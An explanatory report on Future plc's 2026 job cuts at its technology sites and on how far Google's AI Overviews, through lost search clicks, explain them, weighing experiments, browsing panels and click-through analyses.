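# Future's October 2026 job cuts and the effect of Google's AI Overviews on its technology sites

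## The job cuts of October 2026

Future plc is a British publisher of specialist magazines and websites. It is based in Bath, is listed on the London Stock Exchange, and owns about 175 brands. Most of its titles are for consumers, on subjects such as technology, games, fashion and personal finance. A business division publishes for people in particular trades, and the company also owns Go.Compare, a British price comparison website for insurance and other household services.

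Future acquired several of its technology sites by buying other companies. It got Tom's Guide, which reviews products and gives buying advice, when it bought the consumer titles of the American publisher Purch in 2018. In 2019 it bought the publisher Mobile Nations, which owned Android Central and Windows Central. Android Central covers phones and other devices that run Google's Android software, and Windows Central covers Microsoft's products. Future created TechRadar, a news and reviews site, itself. The staff of these sites work in several countries under different employment laws, which makes it harder to tell from news reports who has actually lost a job.

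At the end of September 2026 Future warned some of these people that they were at risk of redundancy, the British term for dismissal because the employer no longer needs the job done. Someone "at risk" has received a warning but still has the job. Future's chief executive attributed the cuts to a decline in search. Press coverage pointed more specifically to Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that appear above or among the ordinary search results and link to some of their sources.

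### The announcement

Future told its staff about the cuts between 28 September and 2 October 2026. The main account is Charlotte Tobitt's (2026) *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*, published on Monday 5 October in Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism. Tobitt named Android Central, Tom's Guide and TechRadar among the titles involved and reported that the affected staff were in the UK, the US and Canada.

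Tobitt had seen the memo that Kevin Li Ying, the chief executive, sent to staff that week. Li Ying wrote that significant changes in the industry, "primarily driven by the decline in search", had led Future to "reluctantly" tell a number of colleagues that their roles were at risk. He acknowledged that this was not the first round of cuts within a year. He said the cuts were no judgement on anyone's work and attributed them to "broader shifts facing the entire media industry and Future directly".

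Tobitt cited a report by The Verge, an American technology site, that Future had laid off everyone who worked at Android Central, including the editor-in-chief and the managing editor. Android Central's "about" page listed six dedicated staff. Future denied that it was closing the site. A spokesperson told Press Gazette that the company "will continue to publish Android Central" and would say more about the site's future "in due course".

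These two statements do not conflict, because The Verge was reporting on the team and Future was talking about the website. A publisher can keep a website going with freelances or with staff from its other titles. Future's spokesperson did not dispute, in the statement Press Gazette printed, that the team had gone. The site was still publishing seven weeks later, on 25 November, when it ran Nickolas Diaz's news story *The market is suffering, and phone makers are reportedly cutting back drastically* (2026), about manufacturers' plans to ship fewer phones in 2027. The story supports Future's statement about the site, but it is not evidence against The Verge's report, because a byline does not show whether the writer is on staff.

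In that story, Diaz described a phone market that had struggled through 2026, partly because demand from AI had left phone makers short of components. A site that publishes phone news and reviews could expect a poor year in such a market even if Google had changed nothing. The weak market may therefore have contributed to the cuts, but this is speculation about one title, and Li Ying gave staff a different reason.

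### "At risk" in Britain, laid off in America

Li Ying's memo used the British phrase "at risk of redundancy", while The Verge reported layoffs. Part of the difference is probably legal. To be able to defend a redundancy at an employment tribunal, a British employer has to warn the affected staff, consult them, choose among them by fair criteria, and consider whether it has other work to offer. If it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, it must also consult a recognised union or elected staff representatives, starting at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect, or 45 days if it proposes 100 or more. During that time the employer can withdraw or shrink the proposal, and some of the people warned will find other posts in the company.

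Most American employees, by contrast, work "at will", meaning the employer can end the job on any day and for any reason the law does not specifically forbid. The federal WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but it applies only to employers with at least 100 staff and generally only where 50 or more people at a single site lose their jobs. Some states have stricter rules. Laying off a website team of six would not meet the federal threshold unless it were part of a much bigger cut at the same site. Canadian employers generally owe staff notice or pay in lieu of it, but small cuts there require no equivalent of the British consultation.

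Other entries in Press Gazette's running list of job losses illustrate the gap. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) recorded on 9 October that the free British newspaper Metro had told 90 employees their jobs were at risk and expected to make 61 of them redundant. The other 29, almost a third, could hope to stay. At the American games site IGN, the process took less than a day. Bo Moore, who managed its technology coverage, wrote that he had logged on early on a Monday in September, edited all seven stories the team published that morning, and lost his job by the time of writing.

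Even in Britain, people sometimes use "redundant" loosely. When the publisher Pink News put its four website reporters at risk of redundancy in March 2026, one of them wrote online that she had been made redundant, while the chief operating officer told Press Gazette that consultation was still going on that week. A headline about redundancies at a British company may therefore refer to proposed cuts, actual dismissals or both.

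Future probably dismissed some staff outright and began consultation with others. According to the footer of Android Central's website, the site is part of Future US Inc, the group's American company. If most of its team had American contracts, Future could have dismissed them in the same week that it was only starting to consult staff in Britain, and both The Verge's wording and Li Ying's would be right. Nobody has published a breakdown by country that would confirm this.

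There is no official total either. Li Ying wrote of "a number of our colleagues", and the only published count is "More than seven people", from Press Gazette's entry for the round, which still gave that figure on 21 October. Tobitt did not explain how she arrived at it. The six people named on Android Central's staff page would make up most of that count, which would then include hardly anyone from Tom's Guide or TechRadar, where staff had also received warnings. The figure is best read as a minimum. The October round may have affected many more than seven people, but it may also have been much smaller than Future's January round.

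### The January round and Windows Central

The January cuts are better documented. *Future plans 45 editorial redundancies at titles including Techradar and Tom’s Guide* (Tobitt, 2026) reported on 26 January 2026 that Future proposed to cut 45 editorial jobs at its technology titles and create 15 new ones, a net loss of 30. Staff had again heard about the cuts the week before. Tom's Guide and TechRadar took the heaviest losses, in both the UK and the US.

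The net figure reflects the change in the newsroom's size, but the number of people who left depends on how many of the 45 moved into the 15 new posts. It could range from 30, if they took all the new posts, to 45, if Future filled every post from outside. In October Tobitt described the 45 redundancies as having been made, which suggests that the proposal went through more or less as announced, but she did not mention how Future had filled the new posts.

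Future explained the January cuts differently to staff and to the press. In an email to staff, management announced a "significant restructure" and said that fundamental changes in "how our content is distributed and how it is consumed" had left the company "no option". A spokesperson told Press Gazette that the company was reducing headcount in some areas "to enable greater focus on future growth areas", which presented the cuts as a choice about where to invest. That explanation had some support, since Future paid £39.9 million for the beauty and fashion brand Sheerluxe in the same week. Neither quotation contains the word "search", although the phrase about distribution could cover it, along with social media, news apps and almost any other way readers reach an article. By October, Li Ying was more definite about the cause.

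Windows Central also lost staff in 2026, but those layoffs are not part of the October total. According to 80 Level's *Windows Central Eliminates Most of Its Gaming Journalists* (2026), Future laid off every full-time member of the site's gaming team except its executive editor, Jez Corden, who broke the news on a podcast and said it had happened the previous week. Corden was to keep the section going with freelancers. 80 Level, a site for people who make games and digital art, could confirm only one departure by name, news and gaming editor Rebecca Spear, and did not know how many others there were.

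The article carries no date, but it was online by June 2026, which rules out the October round. The cuts it describes were most likely those of January. Windows Central is one of Future's technology titles, 80 Level placed the cuts in 2026, and Tobitt's October report counted only one earlier round that year, in January. However, Corden said that the layoffs had reached "pretty much every brand of Future", which is broader than the January proposal Press Gazette described. 80 Level inferred that PC Gamer and GamesRadar+, two of Future's games sites, might have lost people too, but had no confirmation. Corden may have been speaking loosely, or the January cuts may have spread beyond the 45 technology jobs. Press Gazette may also have missed a separate round in the spring, but this is less likely because it follows the company closely.

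If January is right, Windows Central's gaming section may show what Future meant when it promised to keep publishing Android Central. In both cases, the company kept the site online after dismissing most or all of the full-time staff who produced its content.

### Search, or AI Overviews?

The passages of Li Ying's memo that Press Gazette quoted do not mention Google or AI. The words "AI Overviews" come from the headline, and the line beneath it gives as evidence that the UK audience of Tom's Guide was 55% lower than before AI Overviews launched. This comparison shows only that the site's readership fell after the middle of 2024. AI Overviews are a good candidate for the cause, but anything else that changed over the same two years fits the figure just as well.

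The gap between the two phrases is wider than it looks. The number of visits that a website gets from a search engine is the product of three quantities:

visits = searches × share of searches in which the site's link appears × click-through rate

The click-through rate is the share of a search result's appearances that end in a click. In a hypothetical month, people run a million searches on which phone to buy, a link to TechRadar appears in 400,000 of them, and 5% of those appearances end in a click, giving TechRadar 20,000 visits. If Google then puts an AI Overview above the links, and many people read it and stop there, the click-through rate might drop to 2.5% and visits to 10,000. At the original 5% rate, visits would also fall to 10,000 if Google changed its ranking so that TechRadar appeared in only 200,000 searches, or if half of the people asked a chatbot instead of searching Google.

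Each of these is a "decline in search", and they look the same in the publisher's monthly visitor count, but AI Overviews cause only the lower click-through rate. A publisher that has fallen in the rankings can try to recover its place with better or different articles. If its readers have switched to chatbots, Google's search page is not responsible. But if the summaries are taking the clicks, the publisher's complaint is against Google, which may be using the publisher's own articles to supply the answers that replace them.

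Neither Future nor Press Gazette is disinterested, so both accounts call for some caution. A chief executive explaining job losses to staff and shareholders has an obvious reason to prefer a cause outside the company that affects "the entire media industry", and "the decline in search" fits that description, whatever caused it. Press Gazette writes for publishers, many of whom are in dispute with Google over these summaries. These interests don't make either account wrong. Li Ying can see Future's traffic figures, which outsiders cannot. Many of the staff can see them too, so it would have been risky to give them a reason the figures didn't support.

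Publishers were also cutting large numbers of journalists' jobs before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. By Press Gazette's count, which Tobitt gives alongside the 2026 list, British and American news organisations cut about 6,000 jobs in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. The highest total was for 2023, the year before the launch. These are industry-wide totals compiled from public information, so they cannot show why Future cut particular jobs at particular sites. They do show that a media company with falling income can make people redundant without AI Overviews being a cause.

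The causes in the 2026 list are just as mixed, and two cases from the same month as Future's cuts have no obvious connection to search. The BBC was working through a savings programme that Tobitt had earlier linked to falling licence fee income. Hyphen, a site about Muslim life in the UK and Europe, closed because its parent company in the United Arab Emirates had stopped funding it.

AI Overviews led to job losses at Android Central or Tom's Guide only if several things are true. The summaries must stop a good number of people from clicking through to websites, including Future's. The lost visits must have cost the company enough money to matter, and that shortfall, more than the cost of its other plans or a weak phone market, must have led managers to cut these jobs. The memo makes a version of this claim, that the cuts were "primarily driven by the decline in" search, but gives no figures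 for any part of it.

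## How an AI Overview is made and why it can replace a visit

AI Overviews lower a site's click-through rate only if the summary leaves some readers with no reason to open the site. That depends on how Google produces the summary and on what the reader wanted. For most of Google's history, a results page was mainly a list of links, each with a line or two of text from the linked page. For some simple questions, Google also showed a short passage from one website at the top. For an AI Overview, an AI model writes a new text that combines material from several pages.

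### From query to summary

When someone types a query, Google's systems first decide whether to show an overview. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, the company shows one only where it is "additive to classic Search", so many searches produce none. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the systems must have high confidence in the quality of the answer, and that they favour questions where a person wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. Google tries to avoid showing overviews for dangerous or explicit subjects, and for odd queries on which the web has little reliable information.

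If the query qualifies, the model may turn it into several searches that Google runs at the same time, a process the company calls "query fan-out". In its newer guide to AI features, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra searches might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, described the same sequence on a company podcast, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. He said the system splits a complex query, fetches results for each part and combines them into one answer.

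Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the pages from the same web index that supplies the list of links. This step is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date, so without retrieval it would have no information about a laptop that went on sale last week. Recent articles on publishers' sites provide that information.

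A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, then writes the summary, and Google attaches links to pages that support it. Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, said in a March 2026 interview that the company had taught its models how to link to sources. According to a summary of the interview by Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, Google adds link cards for the most trusted sources that match the fan-out searches. A link therefore shows that a page supports the answer but doesn't prove that the model took a particular sentence from that page.

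### What the publisher supplies and gets back

A page has to meet few requirements to be used in an AI Overview. Google must have indexed it and be able to show it with a snippet, and the site must not have used the opt-out that Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* introduced as a test in June 2026. The publisher supplies the explanation, test result or recommendation, which it has paid someone to produce. According to Google's guides, the publisher gets a link in return, along with data on how often the link appears, but the link earns it nothing until someone clicks.

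Google also uses a little of the publisher's text in an ordinary search result, but the snippet usually doesn't give the full answer, so the reader has to click to get the rest. An overview gives the answer first, with a link for readers who want more.

Google argues that the remaining clicks are worth more. It has said since 2024 that people who click from a page with an overview are likely to spend longer on the site. This may well be true, but the average visit could also get longer because overviews were taking visits away. Suppose 100 people open an article, 60 for a fact they can find in ten seconds and 40 to read it properly. If the 60 get their fact from an overview instead, the average visit becomes much longer, even though the site has lost 60 visitors and gained none.

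Google also says that people who use AI Overviews visit a wider range of websites. Fan-out makes this plausible, since a page that ranks well for one of the extra searches can be linked even if it ranks poorly for the original query. That helps small sites more than established ones. A publisher whose buying guide used to be the first result for a popular query may now appear alongside pages that answer only part of it.

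Google was citing Jake Boly's website, where he reviewed training shoes, in its AI answers while people had stopped visiting it. In 2024, Boly complained to the Washington Post that his content was "good enough to scrape and summarize" but not good enough for Google's normal results, as quoted in Wordtracker's *Google rolls out AI overviews for all US users*. His case doesn't clearly show the summary replacing the visit, because his complaint was partly about ranking.

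### Launch dates and frequency

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. Reid (2024), in *Generative AI in Search*, announced them under the slogan "Let Google do the searching for you". The UK followed on 15 August, together with India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* said this rollout would take several weeks, so users did not all begin to see the summaries on the same day. A before-and-after comparison of a site's British readers should therefore use late summer 2024 as its dividing point, about three months later than one for American readers. Google extended AI Overviews to more than 100 countries in October 2024 and to more than 200 countries and territories in May 2025.

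Google does not publish the share of searches that produce an overview. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, found that 18% did in a sample of US adults' searches from March 2025. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches of ten words or more and 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "what" or "why". These figures are more than a year and a half old, and Google has changed the underlying models several times since, so the current overall share could be quite different. The pattern by query type still makes sense, because someone who types only "techradar" is looking for the website rather than an answer to a question.

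### AI Mode and the links of 2026

AI Mode is a separate Google search page that shows an AI answer instead of the usual list of links. It uses the same fan-out method, answers a wider range of queries, and lets people ask follow-up questions without repeating the context. Google began testing it in March 2025 with paying subscribers. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company opened it to all American users on 20 May 2025 and expanded it to more than 40 further countries that October. In May 2026, Google announced in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users.

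In 2026 Google joined AI Overviews to AI Mode. In January, Google's *Just ask anything* announced follow-up questions that lead from an overview straight into AI Mode. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) reported that tapping "Show more" to finish reading an overview now also opened AI Mode. Readers who wanted slightly more than the summary had once been likely to visit one of the linked sites, but Google could now offer them another page of its own.

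Google was also adding links. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026) announced on 6 May that many AI responses would end with suggestions for further reading, shown in an illustration under the heading "Further Exploration". These suggestions link to articles on particular aspects of the subject. A search about green space in cities, for example, might bring up a case study of a restored stream in Seoul. Budaraju also announced more links beside the relevant sentences, previews of a site when a desktop user hovers over a link, labels on links from a reader's news subscriptions, and quotations from forums and social media.

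Three weeks later, Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* brought "Preferred Sources", sites that a user has chosen to see more often, into AI answers and announced a carousel, or row of article links, for questions about developing news. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Also Gains Link Carousels For Developing Topics* (2026) reported that the carousel reached AI Overviews in June and AI Mode in August. On 15 October, Budaraju's *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (2026) announced that Google would show more links within the text, place them higher, and add thumbnail images to the links at the end.

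Google has published little evidence that these link features send publishers more readers overall. It said in 2024 that links within the text were driving higher traffic to publishers' sites, but gave no figure. In 2026 it said that people were twice as likely to click through to a Preferred Source. But people choose sites they already like as Preferred Sources, so they would probably click on them more often even without the label. Both findings also compare one way of showing links with another, whereas publishers need to know how an overview with better links compares with no overview.

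Outside observers were doubtful about the October changes. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, wrote that Google's efforts to drive clicks from AI search seemed to "continue to fail", though he called this a feeling. Gangwar (2026), in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, was unsure whether the new links could offset publishers' losses. In any case, the changes came about two weeks after Future had warned its staff.

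### Three searches

How much of a visit an overview replaces varies with the query, as three invented but ordinary searches show.

Suppose someone searches for how to turn off notifications for a single app on a Samsung phone. The full answer is three or four taps through the settings menu, which an overview can give in two sentences. A technology site's article might also explain what the setting does, show screenshots and suggest related settings, but a reader who only wanted the steps doesn't need the article if they work. If the menu on that phone looks different, a screenshot or a note about software versions becomes useful, and the reader may click.

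The second person searches for "best budget laptop". Fan-out might add searches for laptops under £500, for battery life and for student models. A typical buying guide names a winner, offers some alternatives for particular needs and links to a shop for each. The overview can reproduce most of that list and add product listings, which Google draws partly from data that retailers supply. It may also quote owners on a forum. The reader still needs the site for the evidence behind the choice, such as how the reviewer measured the battery, how the screen looks in daylight and what the cheap model does badly. Some buyers want all of this before they spend several hundred pounds, while others only want to know which laptop to buy.

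Google's latest upgrade also makes its answers look more like buying guides. On 12 November 2026 the company brought a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, to Search, and Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reported that users would see more images, comparison tables and custom-built tools. Southern's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (2026) reported that the model is the default in AI Mode, but that Google uses it in AI Overviews only for the hardest questions. This upgrade too came after Future's cuts and cannot have caused them.

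In the third search, a phone maker has just recalled a model because of battery fires, and someone looks for the news within the hour. Few pages cover the recall yet, and the facts are still changing. Google said in its 2025 explainer that overviews may not appear for breaking stories, where accuracy to the minute is critical. Since June 2026 it has also been able to show a few lines of context followed by the carousel of articles. Either way, the reader still needs a news site for almost all the details, including which handsets the recall covers and what the company has said. By the next day dozens of outlets will have reported those details and the facts will be settled, so an overview can probably answer the question "Is my phone part of the recall?"

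### Why guides are more exposed than reporting

The phone-setting article is easy to replace because its useful content is short, changes slowly and appears on many other sites. If one publisher withdrew its version, Google could build the same answer from the others or from the manufacturer's support page. Google calls material like this "commodity content" and gives the example of seven tips for first-time home buyers, which anyone could write from common knowledge. It advises publishers to produce first-hand reviews and expert accounts instead.

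Breaking news has the opposite qualities for a few hours, and original reporting keeps some of them for longer. A long investigation also loses more in a summary than a settings guide does, because readers often want the detail and evidence as well as the conclusion. Many people visit news sites out of habit, without searching. Few people regularly check a technology site for new settings guides, so those guides depend on search for their readers.

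Hands-on reviews are less likely than how-to articles to lose visits to AI Overviews, although they are less safe than Google's advice might suggest. A language model can't supply a laptop's battery life unless someone has tested it, so Google needs a tester's page to report the result. But "The battery lasted 14 hours" fits in an overview as easily as a menu path does, and a reader who sees it there may not need the page. Original work therefore makes a publisher more likely to earn a link, which is the benefit Google's guide describes, but it brings a visit only when the reader wants more than the result.

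Future's technology sites publish all of these kinds of article. Tom's Guide, which publishes product reviews and buying advice, is relatively likely to lose visits to AI Overviews, and the same is probably true of Android Central's phone guides. A newspaper whose readers come mainly for political reporting should lose a smaller share of its visits.

### When the summary is not enough

Errors in overviews are one reason a reader might still open the site. Soon after the American launch, overviews told people to eat glue and rocks, and Fortune (2025) still mentioned the episode eighteen months later. Google's *AI Overviews*, the company's response at the time, acknowledged some odd and inaccurate answers, attributed them to trouble with nonsensical questions and satire, and said many of the screenshots were fake. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread.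 Those mistakes are weak evidence of how overviews handle common queries about phones and laptops, where good sources are plentiful.

Ordinary errors matter more to a technology site. Google acknowledged in its 2025 explainer that its AI features can misinterpret a page or miss its context. A model might combine the menus of two software versions, or recommend a laptop that shops no longer sell. But an error sends the reader to a publisher only if the reader notices it. Readers notice a wrong menu path within seconds, but they may not notice a poor laptop recommendation until weeks after the purchase, when the publisher has already lost the visit. Google has also replaced the models behind its answers repeatedly since 2024 and reports large gains in factual accuracy, so publishers can't count on errors to bring readers back.

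Summaries are less likely to replace a visit to a publisher's site when the purchase is expensive. A person about to spend £1,500 on a laptop has good reason to read a full review, look at the photographs and check whether a second reviewer agrees, while a product name in a summary is usually enough for someone buying a £15 charging cable. But even the laptop buyer can ask AI Mode which of the recommended models is lightest, then which has the best keyboard, and get each answer from reviews without opening them. If the buyer then goes to a shop through one of Google's product listings, the publisher also misses out on affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when a reader follows its own link and buys.

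## What experiments and browsing data show about lost clicks

Researchers count lost clicks in different ways, and their figures are easy to confuse. The click-through rate is the share of a single link's appearances that end in a click. Clicks per search covers the whole results page and can be more than one, because some people open several links. A zero-click search ends without the user opening any website from the results.

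The same change can look bigger or smaller depending on the measure. If zero-click searches rise from 54% to 72% of all searches, their share has increased by a third. But the share that sends someone to a website, which is the measure that reflects publishers' losses, has fallen by almost two-fifths, from 46% to 28%.

Most Google searches are zero-click searches, and many would be even without AI, because people also use Google to check a spelling or the weather, or they rephrase the query and try again. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research company SparkToro that put the US share as high as 68% in the first four months of 2026. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a similar level in desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025, when 31.1% of Google queries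 led to an outside website. Neither figure shows how many visits websites lost to AI Overviews.

### Why a plain comparison can exaggerate the loss

The easiest approach is to compare searches that showed an overview with searches that did not. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites an analysis of this kind, in which the median zero-click rate was 80% with an overview and 60% without. But Google chooses which searches get an overview, and it favours questions, many of which have short answers that people could often find on the results page before AI Overviews existed. Because of this selection problem, a simple comparison attributes some zero-click searches to the overview that would have ended without a click anyway.

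Suppose people make 100 searches for quick facts and 100 to research a subject. Without overviews, 20 of the quick searches and 60 of the research searches would end in a click. Google then shows overviews on 80 of the quick searches and 20 of the research searches, and each overview cuts the chance of a click by a quarter.

| Type of search | Searches with an overview | Clicks | Searches without | Clicks |
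|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick facts | 80 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| Research | 20 | 9 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 100 | 52 |

The searches with overviews produced 21 clicks and would have produced 28 without them, a loss of 25%. Comparing them with the other searches, which produced 52 clicks, would overstate the loss as 60%.

Researchers can avoid this by randomly choosing who sees an overview, so that both groups make the same mix of searches on average. If they can't run an experiment, they can compare countries where Google launched the feature earlier with countries where it launched later. They can also adjust for differences between queries, but only those they can measure.

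### Hiding the summaries at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran the experiment that deals with selection best. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a Chrome extension. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

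The extension recorded each overview it removed, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches that showed an overview with searches that would have shown one. People who saw the overviews made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. The overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% on those searches and raised the zero-click rate from 54% to 72%. On searches for which Google offered no overview, the two groups made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

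The 38% is a net loss, since the count includes clicks on links inside the overview. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put those clicks at only about 8% of the total.

A revision in June 2026 raised the estimate slightly. In the new figures reported by PPC Land, overviews appeared on about 41% of searches and reduced clicks by 39.8%, from 0.62 without an overview to 0.37 with one. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality*, the researchers also changed people's groups after the first two weeks. People clicked less once they began to see overviews and more once they stopped seeing them, so it is unlikely that one group just happened to contain people who click more.

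The experiment also indicates how large the selection problem is in practice. With overviews hidden, people clicked an average of 0.61 times on searches that would have had one and 0.66 times on the rest, so the affected searches drew only slightly fewer clicks to begin with. Comparing searches with and without overviews in the unchanged group alone would have shown a 40% loss, against 38% in the experiment. Selection therefore added only about two percentage points here, though it could add more in another sample.

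Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, they cut clicks per search by 47%, from 0.60 to 0.32. Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. Google chose where each overview appeared, so part of this difference may come from differences in the kinds of search. The first ordinary result below a top-placed overview lost the most clicks per search, falling from 0.23 to 0.12.

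The June revision also divided searches by purpose. Informational searches, meant to learn something, made up 71% of the total and accounted for the measurable loss. The researchers found no clear effect on navigational searches, meant to find a particular site, or on transactional ones, meant to buy or do something. Those samples were smaller, and overviews appeared on only 15% of navigational and 6% of transactional searches, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. How the researchers classified a search such as "best budget laptop" would matter to a technology publisher, because such a search is partly about learning and partly about buying.

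The experiment's main weakness is its choice of participants. All of them used Chrome on a desktop computer in the United States, and the researchers admitted only people who had recently used Google and browsed widely. Fewer than a third of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey reached the study. The registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, had set a target of about 1,500 participants. People who do paid surveys on a computer may click more readily than the average user, and the experiment provides no evidence about phones. It also removed both the summary and the space it occupied, so it can't show how much of the loss in clicks came from people reading the summary and how much from links moving down the page.

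Across all searches, the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, against 0.52 for the unchanged group. This evidence is weaker because many people dropped out, some by installing other extensions to get the old results page back. Those who stayed were probably more comfortable with AI answers than those who left.

### What Pew's panel did

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found a similar gap a year earlier without changing anyone's results page. It analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, covering 68,879 different Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on another 1%. Counting both kinds of click, the rate was about 40% lower on pages with summaries, almost exactly the experimental figure.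 People were also more likely to end their browsing session after a page with a summary (26%) than after one without (16%).

Pew did not record the results pages its panel had seen, so it ran the same searches again between 7 and 17 April and assumed that any summary that appeared then had also appeared in March. Some searches must have been misclassified. If the errors were random, they would mix searches with and without summaries, making the gap between the two groups look smaller than it was.

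Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the results page Pew collected in April. If the results had changed in the meantime, Pew would have recorded a real click as leaving Google for another site. This may partly explain why only 15% of Pew's ordinary results pages led to a click, compared with about half of comparable searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Pew's individual percentages are therefore doubtful, but the relative gap between them is more useful.

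Pew's team later tested whether the type of query explained the gap. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model that controlled for query length, whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an overview appeared (a reduction of 0.68 in the log-odds). That would lower a 15% chance of a click to about 8%, so the adjustment hardly changed the result. The gap was somewhat narrower for longer queries.

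The model included no data on what people wanted from a search. "iPhone 17 weight" and "iPhone 17 review" have the same length and form, but one line of text is much more likely to satisfy someone who types the first. Chapekis and colleagues therefore make no causal claim. The experiment nevertheless makes their result more persuasive, because it found a loss of the same size by a method that doesn't depend on measuring intent.

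### How Ahrefs arrived at 58%

One of the most widely quoted estimates comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software and has data from Google Search Console. That tool shows site owners how often their links appear in search and how often people click them. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* (Law, April 2025) gave the first estimate, and *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) repeated the calculation with newer data.

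Each time, Ahrefs took 150,000 search terms that triggered an AI Overview and 150,000 informational terms that did not. It then compared the average desktop click-through rate of the top-ranking page before and after the launch. Between December 2023 and December 2025, the rate for terms with overviews fell from 7.3% to 1.6%. For the comparison terms, it fell from 7.6% to 3.9%. Law assumed that without overviews both groups would have declined in the same proportion:

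expected rate = 7.3% × (3.9 ÷ 7.6) = 3.7%

The actual rate of 1.6% was 58% below that. This method is better than comparing the two groups directly because it allows for any fixed difference between them. The estimate would still be wrong if the terms that later got overviews were already losing clicks faster, for instance because Google had been adding other kinds of quick answer to their results pages.

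Law's summary overstates the effect of the overviews. He wrote that for every 100 clicks a top-ranking page could historically earn, Google now keeps 58. In his data, about 78 of every 100 clicks from December 2023 had disappeared two years later. By his method, nearly 49 of these were lost to whatever was also reducing clicks on searches without overviews, and nearly 30 to the overviews. The 58% is those 30 clicks as a share of the 51 he would have expected to remain without overviews. Law suggested that other features on Google's results page, such as the short extracts known as featured snippets, explained the wider fall.

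The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison terms. Their starting rate was 7.6% in December 2023 but 5.6% in March 2024, the starting month of the earlier analysis, although both dates were before the launch. If Law had used 7.6% in the earlier analysis, he would have found a loss of about 13% instead of 34.5%. The two analyses may have used different terms, so the 13% figure isn't a correction, but this sensitivity to the starting rate makes the apparent rise from 34.5% to 58% weak evidence that overviews had become more damaging.

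Click-through rates can also mislead because they fall when a link appears more often, even if it loses no clicks. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) gives an example from the marketing agency's clients. The rate for brands that Google cited in overviews had been dropping since March 2025, but Seer's analysts noticed that appearances had more than doubled while clicks had stayed flat. Seer also found that the rate on searches without overviews rose during 2025, from 2.8% in January to 3.2% in December. That fits poorly with the fall in Law's comparison group, although the periods and websites differ.

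Law's 58% is higher than the experimental 38% partly because it covers only the top-ranking page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, pages in that position lost 48% of their clicks when the overview appeared above them. A loss of around half is therefore plausible for a page that ranks first, but pages further down lose less. Law estimates losses of 33% for fifth place and 19% for tenth.

### Wikipedia and Reddit

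Two further studies measured what happened to individual websites after the launch, and got quite different results. Google launched overviews in the United States in May 2024 but did not make them a default in Germany or France until 2025. So *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared monthly visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the launch, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German, across about 500,000 pairs of articles, and by 4.82% relative to French.

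These numbers are much smaller than 38% because they are averages over all search visits, including those from searches without overviews. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the overviews had affected only American readers, a 5% loss overall would mean a loss of about 13% among them. If a third of their searches had shown an overview, those searches would have lost roughly 39% of their clicks. This calculation shows that a 5% loss for a site is compatible with a 40% loss on the affected searches. It doesn't confirm the experiment, because the one-third is a guess and Google had extended overviews to Britain and other countries before the end of 2024.

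The study's main assumption is that English and German readers would have changed their habits at the same pace without AI Overviews. If Americans took up ChatGPT faster than Germans did, for example, that would look like an effect of AI Overviews. The estimate also depends on the comparison language. A shorter comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.53%, although Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan trust it less because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different readership.

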